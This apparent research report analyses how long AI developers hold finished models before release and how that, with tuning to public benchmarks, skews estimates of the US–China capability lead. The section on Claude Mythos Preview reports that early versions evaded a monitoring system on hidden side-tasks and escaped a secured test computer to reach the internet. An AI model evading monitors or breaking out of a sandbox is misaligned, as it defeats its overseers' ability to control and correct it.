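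AISI and CAISI count from the matching model, as in the second row, so holding B back doesn't change their result. Release delay can still distort it, because the lag depends on how long the leader held A. If A was already working two months before its release, the leader reached a score of 100 ten months before the follower's release, and the eight-month estimate is two months too short. Counting from A can also overstate the lead, because A is slightly weaker than the follower's model. The leader had nothing as good as 102 until month 3, so at that level it was five months ahead of the follower's release, and the eight-month estimate is three months too long.

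Measuring the distance at each score, as Epoch AI did in 2025, mixes the two. Suppose the follower's previous best model scored 92 and its new model scores 102. A was the first to reach the lower eight of those ten points, and B was the first to reach the upper two. If B came out at month 4, the average lag over the ten points is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 months. If B came out at month 7, it is 6.6 months. Holding B for three more months shortens this average by only 0.6 months, but the delay will also shorten the lag at scores from 102 to 110 when the follower reaches them. Over a long series, the holding period of each of the leader's models is weighted by the number of points that model added to the frontier.

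The gap for Kimi K2.6 depends on the counting rule. It is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which passed K2.6's level, and more than eight counting from GPT-5, an earlier frontier model that K2.6 had already passed. Converting either figure into a true lead requires adding the time the leading developer held its model before release (Google DeepMind for Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI for GPT-5) and subtracting the time Moonshot held K2.6. CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 are also counted from GPT-5. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to beat V4 on CAISI's scale, a daily count would have given about five months from the same test results.

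The delay in releasing OpenAI's o3 may have shortened one published estimate. Epoch AI noted in its US–China study that no Chinese model had yet passed o3, and it dated o3 to its release in April 2025 rather than its announcement in December 2024. If the December version was as good as the April one, counting from December would add almost four months, more than half the study's seven-month average, to the Chinese lag on each autumn day when the lag was measured from o3.

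AISI's four-month estimate runs from the release of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so the relevant delay is how long Anthropic and OpenAI held those models before releasing them. Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public that spring, and AISI saw that model make one of the largest jumps in cyber skill since its testing began. But the estimate doesn't start from Mythos Preview, so the restrictions on that model don't shorten it.

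### Private benchmarks are a separate problem

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too small. Some closed models are unreleased, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the developers can't see. Epoch AI thinks open-weight models may do worse there because their developers "more aggressively hillclimb on public benchmarks", that is, keep adjusting a model to raise its score on a known test. Test questions can also end up in the training data.

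This second problem would remain even if developers released every model on the day it first worked. It makes the follower's score too high, whereas a long hold by the leader makes the leader's date too late. Both errors make the follower look closer, so they can add up, but they need different corrections.

DeepSeek V4 shows how large the error in scores can be. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI measured 90% for V4 and 91% for Opus 4.6, and V4 was slightly ahead on three public mathematics contests. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the semi-private part of the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose would put V4 two months behind, and CAISI's put it eight months behind. Both estimates use the same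 release date for V4, so the time DeepSeek held it before release can't explain the six-month difference.

Threshold counts show the same pattern. Open-weight models trail by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private or partly private ones. Both gaps are based on release dates, so if closed labs generally hold their models longer before release, that should shorten both.

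Secrecy may not explain the whole difference. V4 also did badly on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI took from a university's training platform, scoring 32% against Opus 4.6's 46%. The tests where it lags most require long chains of actions or unfamiliar reasoning, so V4 may be weaker at this kind of work whether or not it was tuned to public tests. If so, a longer lag estimate is still right for anyone who cares about such work, but it wouldn't show that V4's public scores are inflated.

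Private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company instead of the developer's own service. If that company sets a model up badly, it scores below its real ability and the lag looks longer. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

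If tuning to public tests adds three points to an open-weight model's ECI score, removing them lengthens the lag by about 2.6 months on average, at 14 points a year. The effect on a single model can be much larger or smaller, because the frontier score rises in steps. If an open-weight model has to beat a closed model outright to count as having caught up with it, taking three points off K2.6 would put it below GPT-5 and move the start of its lag from November to August 2025.

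Delays and tuning may still be connected. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that while American labs spend months testing a finished model before release, Chinese labs use the time to keep raising their benchmark scores. If so, a longer American delay would cause both errors, giving the leader a later release date and the follower a higher score. But some of the follower's gain may be real progress, since extra months of work can also make a model better in general. Researchers can separate that progress from benchmark tuning only by using tests the developers haven't seen.

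Missing models are harder to correct for than inflated scores. Epoch AI can rate a model only if it has enough public benchmark results. Its 2026 data lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "unreleased", with no ECI score. Open-weight models can be missing too. V4 Pro had no score when Epoch AI finished its analysis in May, and in 2025 Epoch AI warned that the gap then looked too large because it couldn't yet rate gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2. Leaving out such models makes the follower look further behind, but only until somebody runs the tests, which anyone with enough computing power can do once the weights are public. For an unreleased closed model, outsiders have to wait for the developer.

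CAISI's estimate deals with much of the problem of public tests but not with release delay, because it compares only publicly released models. Judging by METR's access to GPT-5, OpenAI had the model for at least four weeks before release. At GPT-5's level, the true lead over DeepSeek was therefore at least nine months, minus however long DeepSeek had V4 before releasing it.

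## How long the leading closed developers have held their models

Developers rarely publish the date a closed model first worked, but some have given one in system cards or executives' remarks, and outside testers have sometimes recorded when they got access. The table lists these dates for 14 cases. Most release dates come from Epoch AI. A dash marks a stage that is undated or didn't happen.

| Model | Earliest evidence that it worked | Announcement | Restricted preview | General release | Documented interval |
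|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | — | 14 March 2023 | 6–7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | January–April 2024, training | June 2024 | — | June 2024 | 2–5 months, on the likelier reading |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024, announcement | 20 December 2024 | — | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| Grok-3 mini (xAI) | 19 February 2025, announcement | 19 February 2025 | — | 9 April 2025 | 49 days, possibly not a hold |
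| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 10 July 2025, outside testing | 7 August 2025 | — | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | — | 18 November 2025 | — | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Late in training, undated | 5 February 2026 | — | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, internal use | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic decided against it | 42 days to the preview |
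| Muse Spark (Meta) | — | 8 April 2026 | — | 8 April 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Internal use, undated | 16 April 2026 | — | 16 April 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Internal use, undated | 23 April 2026 | — | 23 April 2026 | None |
| AI Co-Mathematician (Google DeepMind) | 8 May 2026, announcement | 8 May 2026 | — | Not by 28 May 2026 | At least 20 days |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Internal use, undated | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | None |
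| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | By August 2026, internal use | — | — | None planned | Still running |

The intervals in the last column start from different events, so they can't be ranked. Counting from an announcement or from outside testing gives a minimum for how long the developer held the model. Counting from the end of training can overstate it, because the developer may keep improving the model afterwards.

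### GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, roughly six and a half to seven and a half months later. People usually give the delay as six months, but they describe that period differently. Pistillo treats it as time when the model was available inside OpenAI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* says OpenAI reported spending it on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. If iteration means that OpenAI was still changing the model, some of the delay was development, and the capability date of the released version may fall well after August.

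Even so, a hold of this length makes a large difference to a lead. The longest Chinese lag Epoch AI found was 14 months, behind GPT-4. If GPT-4 was already as good when training ended as it was at launch, OpenAI's true lead at that level was 20 or 21 months, minus however long the Chinese developer had held its own model.

The only evidence on how long Anthropic held Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a remark by Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained it nine to 12 months earlier, or between about January and April 2024. Anthropic released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an upgraded one in October, and Amodei didn't make clear which he meant. One forum reader calculated that Anthropic held the model for two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one.

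The longer readings are hard to believe. If the October model had been ready by April, Anthropic would have had to launch a weaker model in June while holding back a better one for another four months. Developers can do this, and Anthropic did something similar in 2026, but nothing in Amodei's remark suggests it happened here. He more likely meant the June version, or the original training that preceded both versions. Two to five months is therefore the better estimate of the hold. If he was dating pre-training, the hold was shorter, because post-training would have taken up some of that time.

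OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and opened access 117 days later, in April 2025. If the December version was about as capable as the April one, OpenAI held the model for at least those 117 days. In the meantime, on 31 January, it released o3-mini, a weaker related model that Epoch AI scores at about 142 on the ECI, compared with 147 for o3.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented hold of any recent model. Anthropic gave its staff a first early version on 24 February 2026 and began the restricted preview 42 days later. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. People sometimes mistake the 105 days for the time Anthropic held Mythos Preview before release.

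The 42-day figure is uncertain at both ends. Before 24 February, a small group had already spent 24 hours testing the first version that Anthropic considered fit for internal use, so the model was working at least a day earlier. Earlier snapshots also existed, and Anthropic later concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on one of them. At the other end, some outsiders had the model before the preview. Anthropic reports that it shared earlier versions with "some external pilot users", and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the launch partners had access well before 7 April, based partly on Anthropic's statement that it deployed the model internally first and then released it to a small outside group. Without a date for the first outside use, we can say only that it came less than 42 days after staff got the model.

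Most of the published results come from the final snapshot, not the version that staff received in February, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times between the two. scaling01 also doubts that the two versions were the same. The capability date depends on how much the model improved in those six weeks.

Anthropic hasn't published a February score on its general index, but it has described what the early versions could do. In the 24-hour review, the first version was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitoring system detecting them, and much better at reasoning without writing out its steps. Another early version, which staff were already using, broke out of a secured test computer when a simulated user told it to, using a multi-step exploit to reach the internet. The training changes Anthropic describes were mostly meant to stop this kind of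 reckless behaviour, so the early versions probably had much of the final model's ability, including the hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict it. But if some of that ability came later, Anthropic held a model capable of the published results for less than 42 days.

Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, a newer model available only to selected partners. Fable 5 adds classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as hacking, biology or building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers one goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. scaling01 guesses that Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, meaning trained on its outputs.

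The 105 days can still measure how long Anthropic held back a level of capability, because releasing a successor at the same level ends the delay. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, which uses internal test results, Mythos 5 scores 161.3 and the best snapshot of Mythos Preview scores 158.9, with overlapping margins of error. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 except where the classifiers intervene. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already at that level, Anthropic made its general ability public after about 105 days.

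On hacking, it did not. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks but far ahead of Opus 4.8, and because of the classifiers Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Anyone measuring the lead in cyber skill would find that on 9 June Anthropic was still holding back the level it had reached in February. The same launch therefore ends one holding period and leaves another running. (The US government also restricted Fable 5 after its release.)

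The choice of date will matter once a Chinese model reaches this level. If that happens on 7 March 2027, as scaling01's trend line suggests, the lag will be just under nine months counted from Fable 5, or 11 months counted from the restricted preview, as scaling01 does. When scaling01 made this projection in July 2026, Mythos Preview didn't affect the backward-looking gap, because the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was well below Mythos Preview's level.

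### What is known about other recent models

For most models, there is evidence of internal use but no starting date. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying it used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a version that wasn't final. Neither statement helps to estimate how long the developer held the model, since both would be true even if internal use had lasted only a week.

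How long Anthropic held Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release is no better documented, although the company describes their internal use at length. Its staff used the model extensively before release, and Anthropic took examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. METR also had a snapshot before release. All of this could have taken a few weeks or several months.

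There is even less evidence on Google, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI gives the same date for the announcement and release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and of Meta's Muse Spark. This only shows that the companies announced these models when they were ready to sell them, not that they release faster than OpenAI. OpenAI's o3 would also have matching dates if the company had waited to announce it until its release in April.

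Epoch AI's two date columns can't serve as a list of holding periods either. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Flash are two months apart because Epoch AI tested a June 2025 version of a model announced in April. The seven-week gap for xAI's Grok-3 mini may have a similar explanation. Its later date belongs to the beta version that Epoch AI tested, and customers may have had another way to use the model before then. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the publication date comes six days after the release.

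The AI Co-Mathematician is a clearer case. Google DeepMind announced it on 8 May 2026, and Epoch AI still listed it as unreleased when Epoch finished its analysis on 28 May, so it was held for at least 20 days. Its capability level is unknown because it has no ECI score.

The record isn't enough to estimate a typical holding period for each company, or even to show that OpenAI's holds have varied. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about half a year, o3 for at least four months and GPT-5 for at least four weeks, so all three holds could have been equally long. Interconnects' ranking, with Anthropic slowest and OpenAI faster, may be right, but these dates aren't enough to test it.

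### Have holds become longer or shorter?

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) states that the period in which models are available only internally has become shorter. It cites OpenAI's internal use of GPT-4 for about six months, compared with three weeks of testing by contractors before GPT-5's release. The first figure covers the whole period of internal use, but the second covers only the time METR had access, and a footnote acknowledges that OpenAI may have been testing GPT-5 for longer. METR in fact received its first version four weeks before the launch, not three. The comparison would be valid only if OpenAI gave METR the model almost as soon as it worked.

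The pace of releases is better evidence for the same conclusion. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, four to eight weeks apart. Each model scores higher than the one before on Epoch AI's scale. If OpenAI never launches a model while it has a better one ready, then GPT-5.5 wasn't ready when GPT-5.4 came out, and OpenAI held it for at most seven weeks. By the same reasoning, it held each of the other models for no longer than the gap before that model's release.

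This argument depends on OpenAI not keeping a queue of unreleased models. A developer could release a model every month and still hold each one for three months if it always had two or three more waiting. Competition discourages a long queue because a rival can overtake a model that sits unused, so the assumption seems reasonable for routine upgrades.

Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May did not show how capable its strongest model was. It already had Mythos Preview in-house, and it states that neither Opus model advanced its capability frontier. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.7 at about 156, and scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161. Anthropic may have held the two Opus models only briefly, but an outsider who measured its progress by its releases would have missed about five points.

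The gap may have continued since then. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes two more internal models. The first is similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. The second, "Model 2", is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is for internal use only. Its improvement over Mythos 5 is smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was probably only modestly ahead of its own released models on general ability at that point. But Model 2 will never have a release date, and its holding period will end only when Anthropic or a rival releases an equally capable model.

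scaling01 suspected in July 2026 that OpenAI was holding back its best models as well, and presumed that GPT-6 had already finished training. That was an inference from the outside, and it came without a date.

Developers may hold models longer if the models are good at AI research. Delaney and colleagues think companies may become reluctant to release such models because doing so would help their competitors. One of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expects labs to keep a large model private and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Each distilled model could then go on sale within days of first working while the large one stayed private indefinitely, so even a complete record of how long released models were held would leave out the large model. Other interviewees pointed to pressure to release models sooner, above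 all the need to earn money from new capabilities.

Most likely, routine upgrades now reach the public faster than GPT-4 did, while since early 2026 Anthropic, at least, has held some of its strongest models for longer or kept them private. The evidence for faster upgrades is mainly the pace of releases, and that for longer delays is a handful of models from one company. A single average delay for all closed models would hide this difference and would be a poor correction for estimates of the current lead, which depends on the strongest models.

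### Why long holds dominate the record

The known holds are not a random sample, because a developer has little reason to write about the time between training and release when nothing unusual happens. OpenAI had reason to mention GPT-4's six months, because they showed how carefully it had prepared the model. Anthropic gave a starting date for Mythos Preview while explaining a safety review that it had never done before. Opus 4.7 went through no such review, and Anthropic mentioned its internal use without giving a date.

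This makes the average hold look longer than it is. Suppose a developer holds nine models for one month each and a tenth for six months. The true average is 1.5 months. If the public learns about the six-month hold and only one of the others, the recorded average is 3.5 months. An analyst who uses that figure will overestimate the hold by 2.5 months for each of the nine ordinary models and underestimate it by 2.5 months for the tenth.

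Announcements cause a similar bias. How long OpenAI held o3 is known because the company showed the model early, and companies are more likely to show off a model that is far better than the last one. In the interviews, researchers said that news of internal progress gets out through boasting and leaks by insiders. Both are more likely for a breakthrough than for a small upgrade.

Counting only completed holds also creates a bias in the opposite direction, because it omits models that a developer never releases or hasn't released yet, and their holds may be the longest. If the developer in the example has an eleventh model that it has already held back for eight months, leaving it out lowers the average. The usual remedy is to record that model's hold as "at least eight months" and use statistical methods designed for incomplete durations. That requires knowing that the model exists and how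 good it is, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

The two biases don't reliably cancel, because the short holds missing from the public record are mostly those of ordinary releases, while the missing long holds are mostly those of models at the internal frontier. An average from that record is therefore likely to be too high for a model like Opus 4.7 and may be far too low for a company's best model.

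Recent estimates of the American lead mainly count from ordinary releases. CAISI counts from GPT-5, Epoch AI's gap for Kimi K2.6 starts from Gemini 3 Pro, and AISI's cyber comparisons use Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Of these five models, only GPT-5 has a dated minimum holding time in the table. For Opus 4.6, the starting point of AISI's four-month estimate, Anthropic reports only that a growing number of its staff used late-training snapshots. If staff used the snapshots for six weeks before release, and the snapshots were already as good as the final model, the American lead at that level was five and a half months, minus the time the Chinese developer held its own model.

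## How quickly open-weight and Chinese developers release their models

Correcting a measured lead also requires knowing the follower's holding period, which many people assume is close to zero. According to Interconnects, Chinese labs release much faster than American ones, and ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for the same reason. If the assumption is right, an analyst can add the leader's whole holding period to the measured lead.

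Few dates are available to test this. The table uses the release log in DeepSeek's developer documentation (2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* gives the months for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* gives the months for Kimi K2 and K2.5.

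| Model | Earliest dated evidence that it worked | Release | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 26 December 2024 | Not established |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 20 January 2025 | Not established |
| DeepSeek V4 | 11 February 2026, app test of what may have been V4 | 24 April 2026 (preview) | 72 days, if it was V4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 September 2026, beta test | 10 September 2026 | At least 2 days |
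| DeepSeek V4.1 Pro | By 8 November 2026, users' reports | Not by 13 November 2026 | At least 5 days, if the reports are right |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 (Moonshot) | None | July 2025 and January 2026 | Not established |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | None | 16 July 2026 hosted, 27 July weights | Not established |
| GLM-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 (Z.ai) | None | June, August and 23 November 2026 | Not established |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | None | July 2026 (preview) | Not established |
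| Qwen 4 (Alibaba) | None | By late November 2026, hosted only | Not established |

DeepSeek published detailed figures on how it trained DeepSeek-V3, but not the date training ended. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens (fragments of text), and V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion, so pre-training took about 55 days. Post-training used only 5,000 chip-hours, less than three hours on the whole cluster. All the training together comes to about 57 days. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, so if training ran continuously on the full cluster and ended that day, it started around 30 October. If it started three weeks earlier, the extra time went to interruptions, work that needed few chips, or holding a finished model.

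DeepSeek updated its older V2.5 model 16 days before releasing V3. This is weak evidence that V3 wasn't ready at the time, because updating an old product takes little effort. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and 61 days after R1-Lite, an earlier reasoning model in the same line, but we can't tell from either interval when R1's training ended.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek V4 is the best evidence that Chinese developers do not always release their models at once. According to Exame's *DeepSeek testa modelo com 1 milhão de tokens* (2026), DeepSeek began a gradual test of a model that could read a million tokens on its website and app on 11 February 2026. 陳 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek今年春節再爆「驚奇」？* that the API stayed on V3.2, which could read only 128,000. V4, which also reads a million tokens, came out 72 days after the test began. An unnamed person in the industry said the test was the last one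 before V4, then due in mid-February, but DeepSeek did not confirm this.

Other reports from that month suggest that V4 existed in some form. A US official described DeepSeek's newest model as already trained, and The Decoder expected its release within a week (*Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*). Two people told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' head start to adapt their software to V4, according to Business Day's *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026), published 57 days before the release.

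It is less clear that the February model was as good as the April one. Chipmakers can start adapting their software once they know a model's design, even if its training isn't finished. "Trained" may also have meant only pre-trained. V4's post-training was a long process. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then training a single model to imitate them all. If that work continued into April, DeepSeek held the finished model only briefly before releasing it.

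etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek新模型上下文達百萬級token，可處理超長文本* (2026) reported that the model in the February test had knowledge up to May 2025. This dates its training data, and developers can collect data long before training ends, so it would be a mistake to conclude that DeepSeek had held the model since May.

The app test also makes V4's release date ambiguous, though this doesn't affect the true lead. The app's users were outsiders, so if they were already using V4, it was released to them on 11 February by the strict definition. It is unknown how long DeepSeek had held the model before then.

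The choice of date changes the measured lead a lot, though. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. The lag from that date is 8.5 months to the April preview and 6.2 months to the February test. METR had access to a version of GPT-5 by 10 July, so OpenAI had the model by then. If that version and the February model were already as capable as the released models, the true lead was about 7.1 months. If V4 reached that level only on its release day, the true lead was at least 9.5 months.

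DeepSeek called the April models a preview and released the official V4 Pro on 13 August, 111 days later. Those 111 days should not be counted as a hold, because the August version was reportedly a better model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) cites DeepSeek as saying that it had greatly enhanced agent capabilities (carrying out tasks over many steps), and *DeepSeek V4 Pro发布，支持100万token上下文、双 API 兼容* (杨, 2026) describes it as much stronger than the preview. An analyst who used the August date but kept GPT-5 as the comparison would get a lag of more than 12 months, because they would be combining the August version's release date with the preview's test results. On several tests in DeepSeek's own table, the August version comes close to Claude Fable 5, which was then only about two months old. These figures should be treated with care, since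 CAISI estimated a much longer lag for the preview.

DeepSeek took much less time to release V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model. It announced the beta test on 8 September, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek’s New Model Shows Significantly Improved Performance in Internal Beta Testing* (2026), and released the model two days later. The hosted service and the weights were both available at launch, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). The delay was at least two days, since DeepSeek must have had a working model before it could invite testers.

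Signs of a similar test of V4.1 Pro appeared in early November. A developer ran the V4 Pro service through his own 50 tasks, and it passed 32, up from 24 for the August version, according to 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026). He counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded three times in a row. The score for tasks where it succeeded at least once had barely changed, so the gain was mainly in reliability. Users inferred that DeepSeek had quietly switched some of them to V4.1 Pro. If they were right, some outsiders had access to the model before it had a release date.

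### Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The first date is the right one for comparing K3 with a closed American model, and using the second would lengthen a four-month lag to 4.4 months. Moonshot had the weights for at least eleven days before publishing them, but these dates don't show how long it had K3 before 16 July.

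The time between releases puts a rough upper limit on how long a developer held a finished model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, 87 days before K3. If it would not have released K2.6 with K3 already finished, it held K3 for less than 87 days. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* notes that Moonshot also released a coding model, K2.7-Code, six weeks before K3. That would lower the limit to six weeks, but a company might well release a specialised model built on older weights while holding a finished flagship.

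The same reasoning gives limits of about two months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and about three for GLM-5.4. As with OpenAI, these limits depend on the company having no queue of finished models, and they apply in the same way to American and Chinese developers. Short gaps between releases therefore don't show that Chinese labs hold their models for less time than OpenAI does.

Some of these companies publish unfinished models, which is better evidence that they release quickly. DeepSeek released an experimental V3.2 in September 2025, two months before the final version, and did much the same with V4. Kimi K3.1-Pro, from November 2026, may be K3 with further post-training, according to Unemployment Labs. A developer that publishes an early version and then keeps improving it lets outsiders see each level of capability soon after reaching it. Anthropic instead changed Mythos Preview in-house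 for six weeks before its partners got the final version.

Alibaba is hard to classify as a fast open-weight developer because it keeps some of its best models closed. Qwen 4, like Qwen3-Max before it, is available only through Alibaba's API, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. No end-of-training date is public for Qwen 4 or the July preview of Qwen3.8-Max, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese developers hold back closed flagship models longer than open-weight ones.

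### Models that are held and models that are late

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had still hoped to complete training by the end of the year, according to The Standard. The model wasn't finished, so its holding period hadn't begun, although someone following only release schedules could think Z.ai was holding back a finished model.

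The difference matters because finishing a model late changes the true lead, while holding back a finished model does not. Suppose a follower's release slips from November to February. If training takes three months longer, both the capability date and the release date move, so the true lead and the measured lead each grow by three months. If the follower finishes on time and then waits, only the measured lead grows, and the analyst has to subtract the three months. So far, GLM-5.5 needs no such correction.

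Reports differ on why GLM-5.5 is late. Tom's Hardware blames reduced access to advanced chips. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, and feared that new US limits on renting chips abroad would push the launch into early 2027 or later. Those limits took effect only on 19 November, so they better explain the feared further delay than the missed date. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

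DeepSeek had already postponed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). A person who knows Moonshot's operations expects Kimi K4 to slip to around the middle of 2027 if the company loses its overseas computing power. A chip shortage could also hold back a finished model if the developer lacked the chips to serve it to customers, but nobody has reported that in these cases.

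### Western open-weight models

A developer that publishes its weights can still be slow to release a model, as OpenAI was with GPT-2, which it delayed by 264 days. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what the model could do if someone retrained it for harmful purposes, as Commey notes. A developer has more reason to run such tests before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, because it can't take back published weights. Another reason to wait is that AI developers usually share major models with chipmakers before release, according to Business Day, so that the models run well on common hardware. Open-weight developers need this more, since their users run the models on machines the developers don't control.

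More recent Western releases include Google's Gemma 4, from April 2026, and Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in late November. Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the firm Artificial Analysis. That is level with Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8-27B but well below Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, and the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. Inkling's release history is therefore weak evidence of how long a developer would wait before releasing an open-weight model at the frontier. No Western open-weight model, gpt-oss included, is a counterpart to K3 or V4 Pro, so it is unclear whether their developers' release habits come from making open models or from being Chinese.

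### A range for the follower's holding period

The leading Chinese developers plausibly take between a few days and about two and a half months to get from capability date to general hosted access. The lower end is based on V4.1 Flash. The upper end is based on V4 and assumes that the February test model was already about as good as the April release. One month is a reasonable working value, but it is a guess. Measuring to the publication of weights instead adds eleven days for K3 and nothing for V4.1 Flash.

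This range is a judgement and has no probability attached. Both ends come from one company, and no Chinese model in the table has both a confirmed capability date and a release date. The upper end could be too low. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Even if it had no better model ready that day, it could have held V4 for up to 144 days (nearly five months) before releasing it.

Even so, the range is enough to rule out a fixed correction that assumes the follower releases its models without delay. If the leader held its model for six months, the true lead is three and a half to six months longer than the measured lead. If the leader held its model for two months, the true lead could be anywhere from almost two months longer than the measured lead to about two weeks shorter, so release dates could be overstating the American lead.

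## Safety testing and other causes of unequal delays

People usually attribute the difference between American and Chinese holding periods to safety testing. They may be right, but the length of a test can differ from the delay it causes.

Suppose a leader needs eight weeks to test a finished model and five to prepare the product. It does both at once, so it holds the model for eight weeks. A follower also does both at once but needs only one week to test and four to prepare, so it holds its model for four. Without testing, the leader would hold its model for five weeks and the follower for four, so testing accounts for three weeks of the four-week difference. If the leader's tests took only four weeks, they would add no delay, because preparing the product would still take five. No developer has published these figures for a real model, so any estimate of testing's share has to rest on indirect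 evidence.

### Which rules make developers wait

Among the main rules and policies, only an American executive order specifies a number of days. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it gives the government up to 30 days to review one of the strongest models before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that general release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing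 or pre-clearance.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets conditions for release instead of a fixed waiting period. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework requires safety evaluations before deployment in several areas, including cybersecurity and biological threats. The "Critical" level in cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. At that level, OpenAI must have stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so the delay lasts as long as the safeguards take to build.

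Anthropic made a similar open-ended commitment in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises government partners early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test it before broad release, but doesn't specify how long the early access will last.

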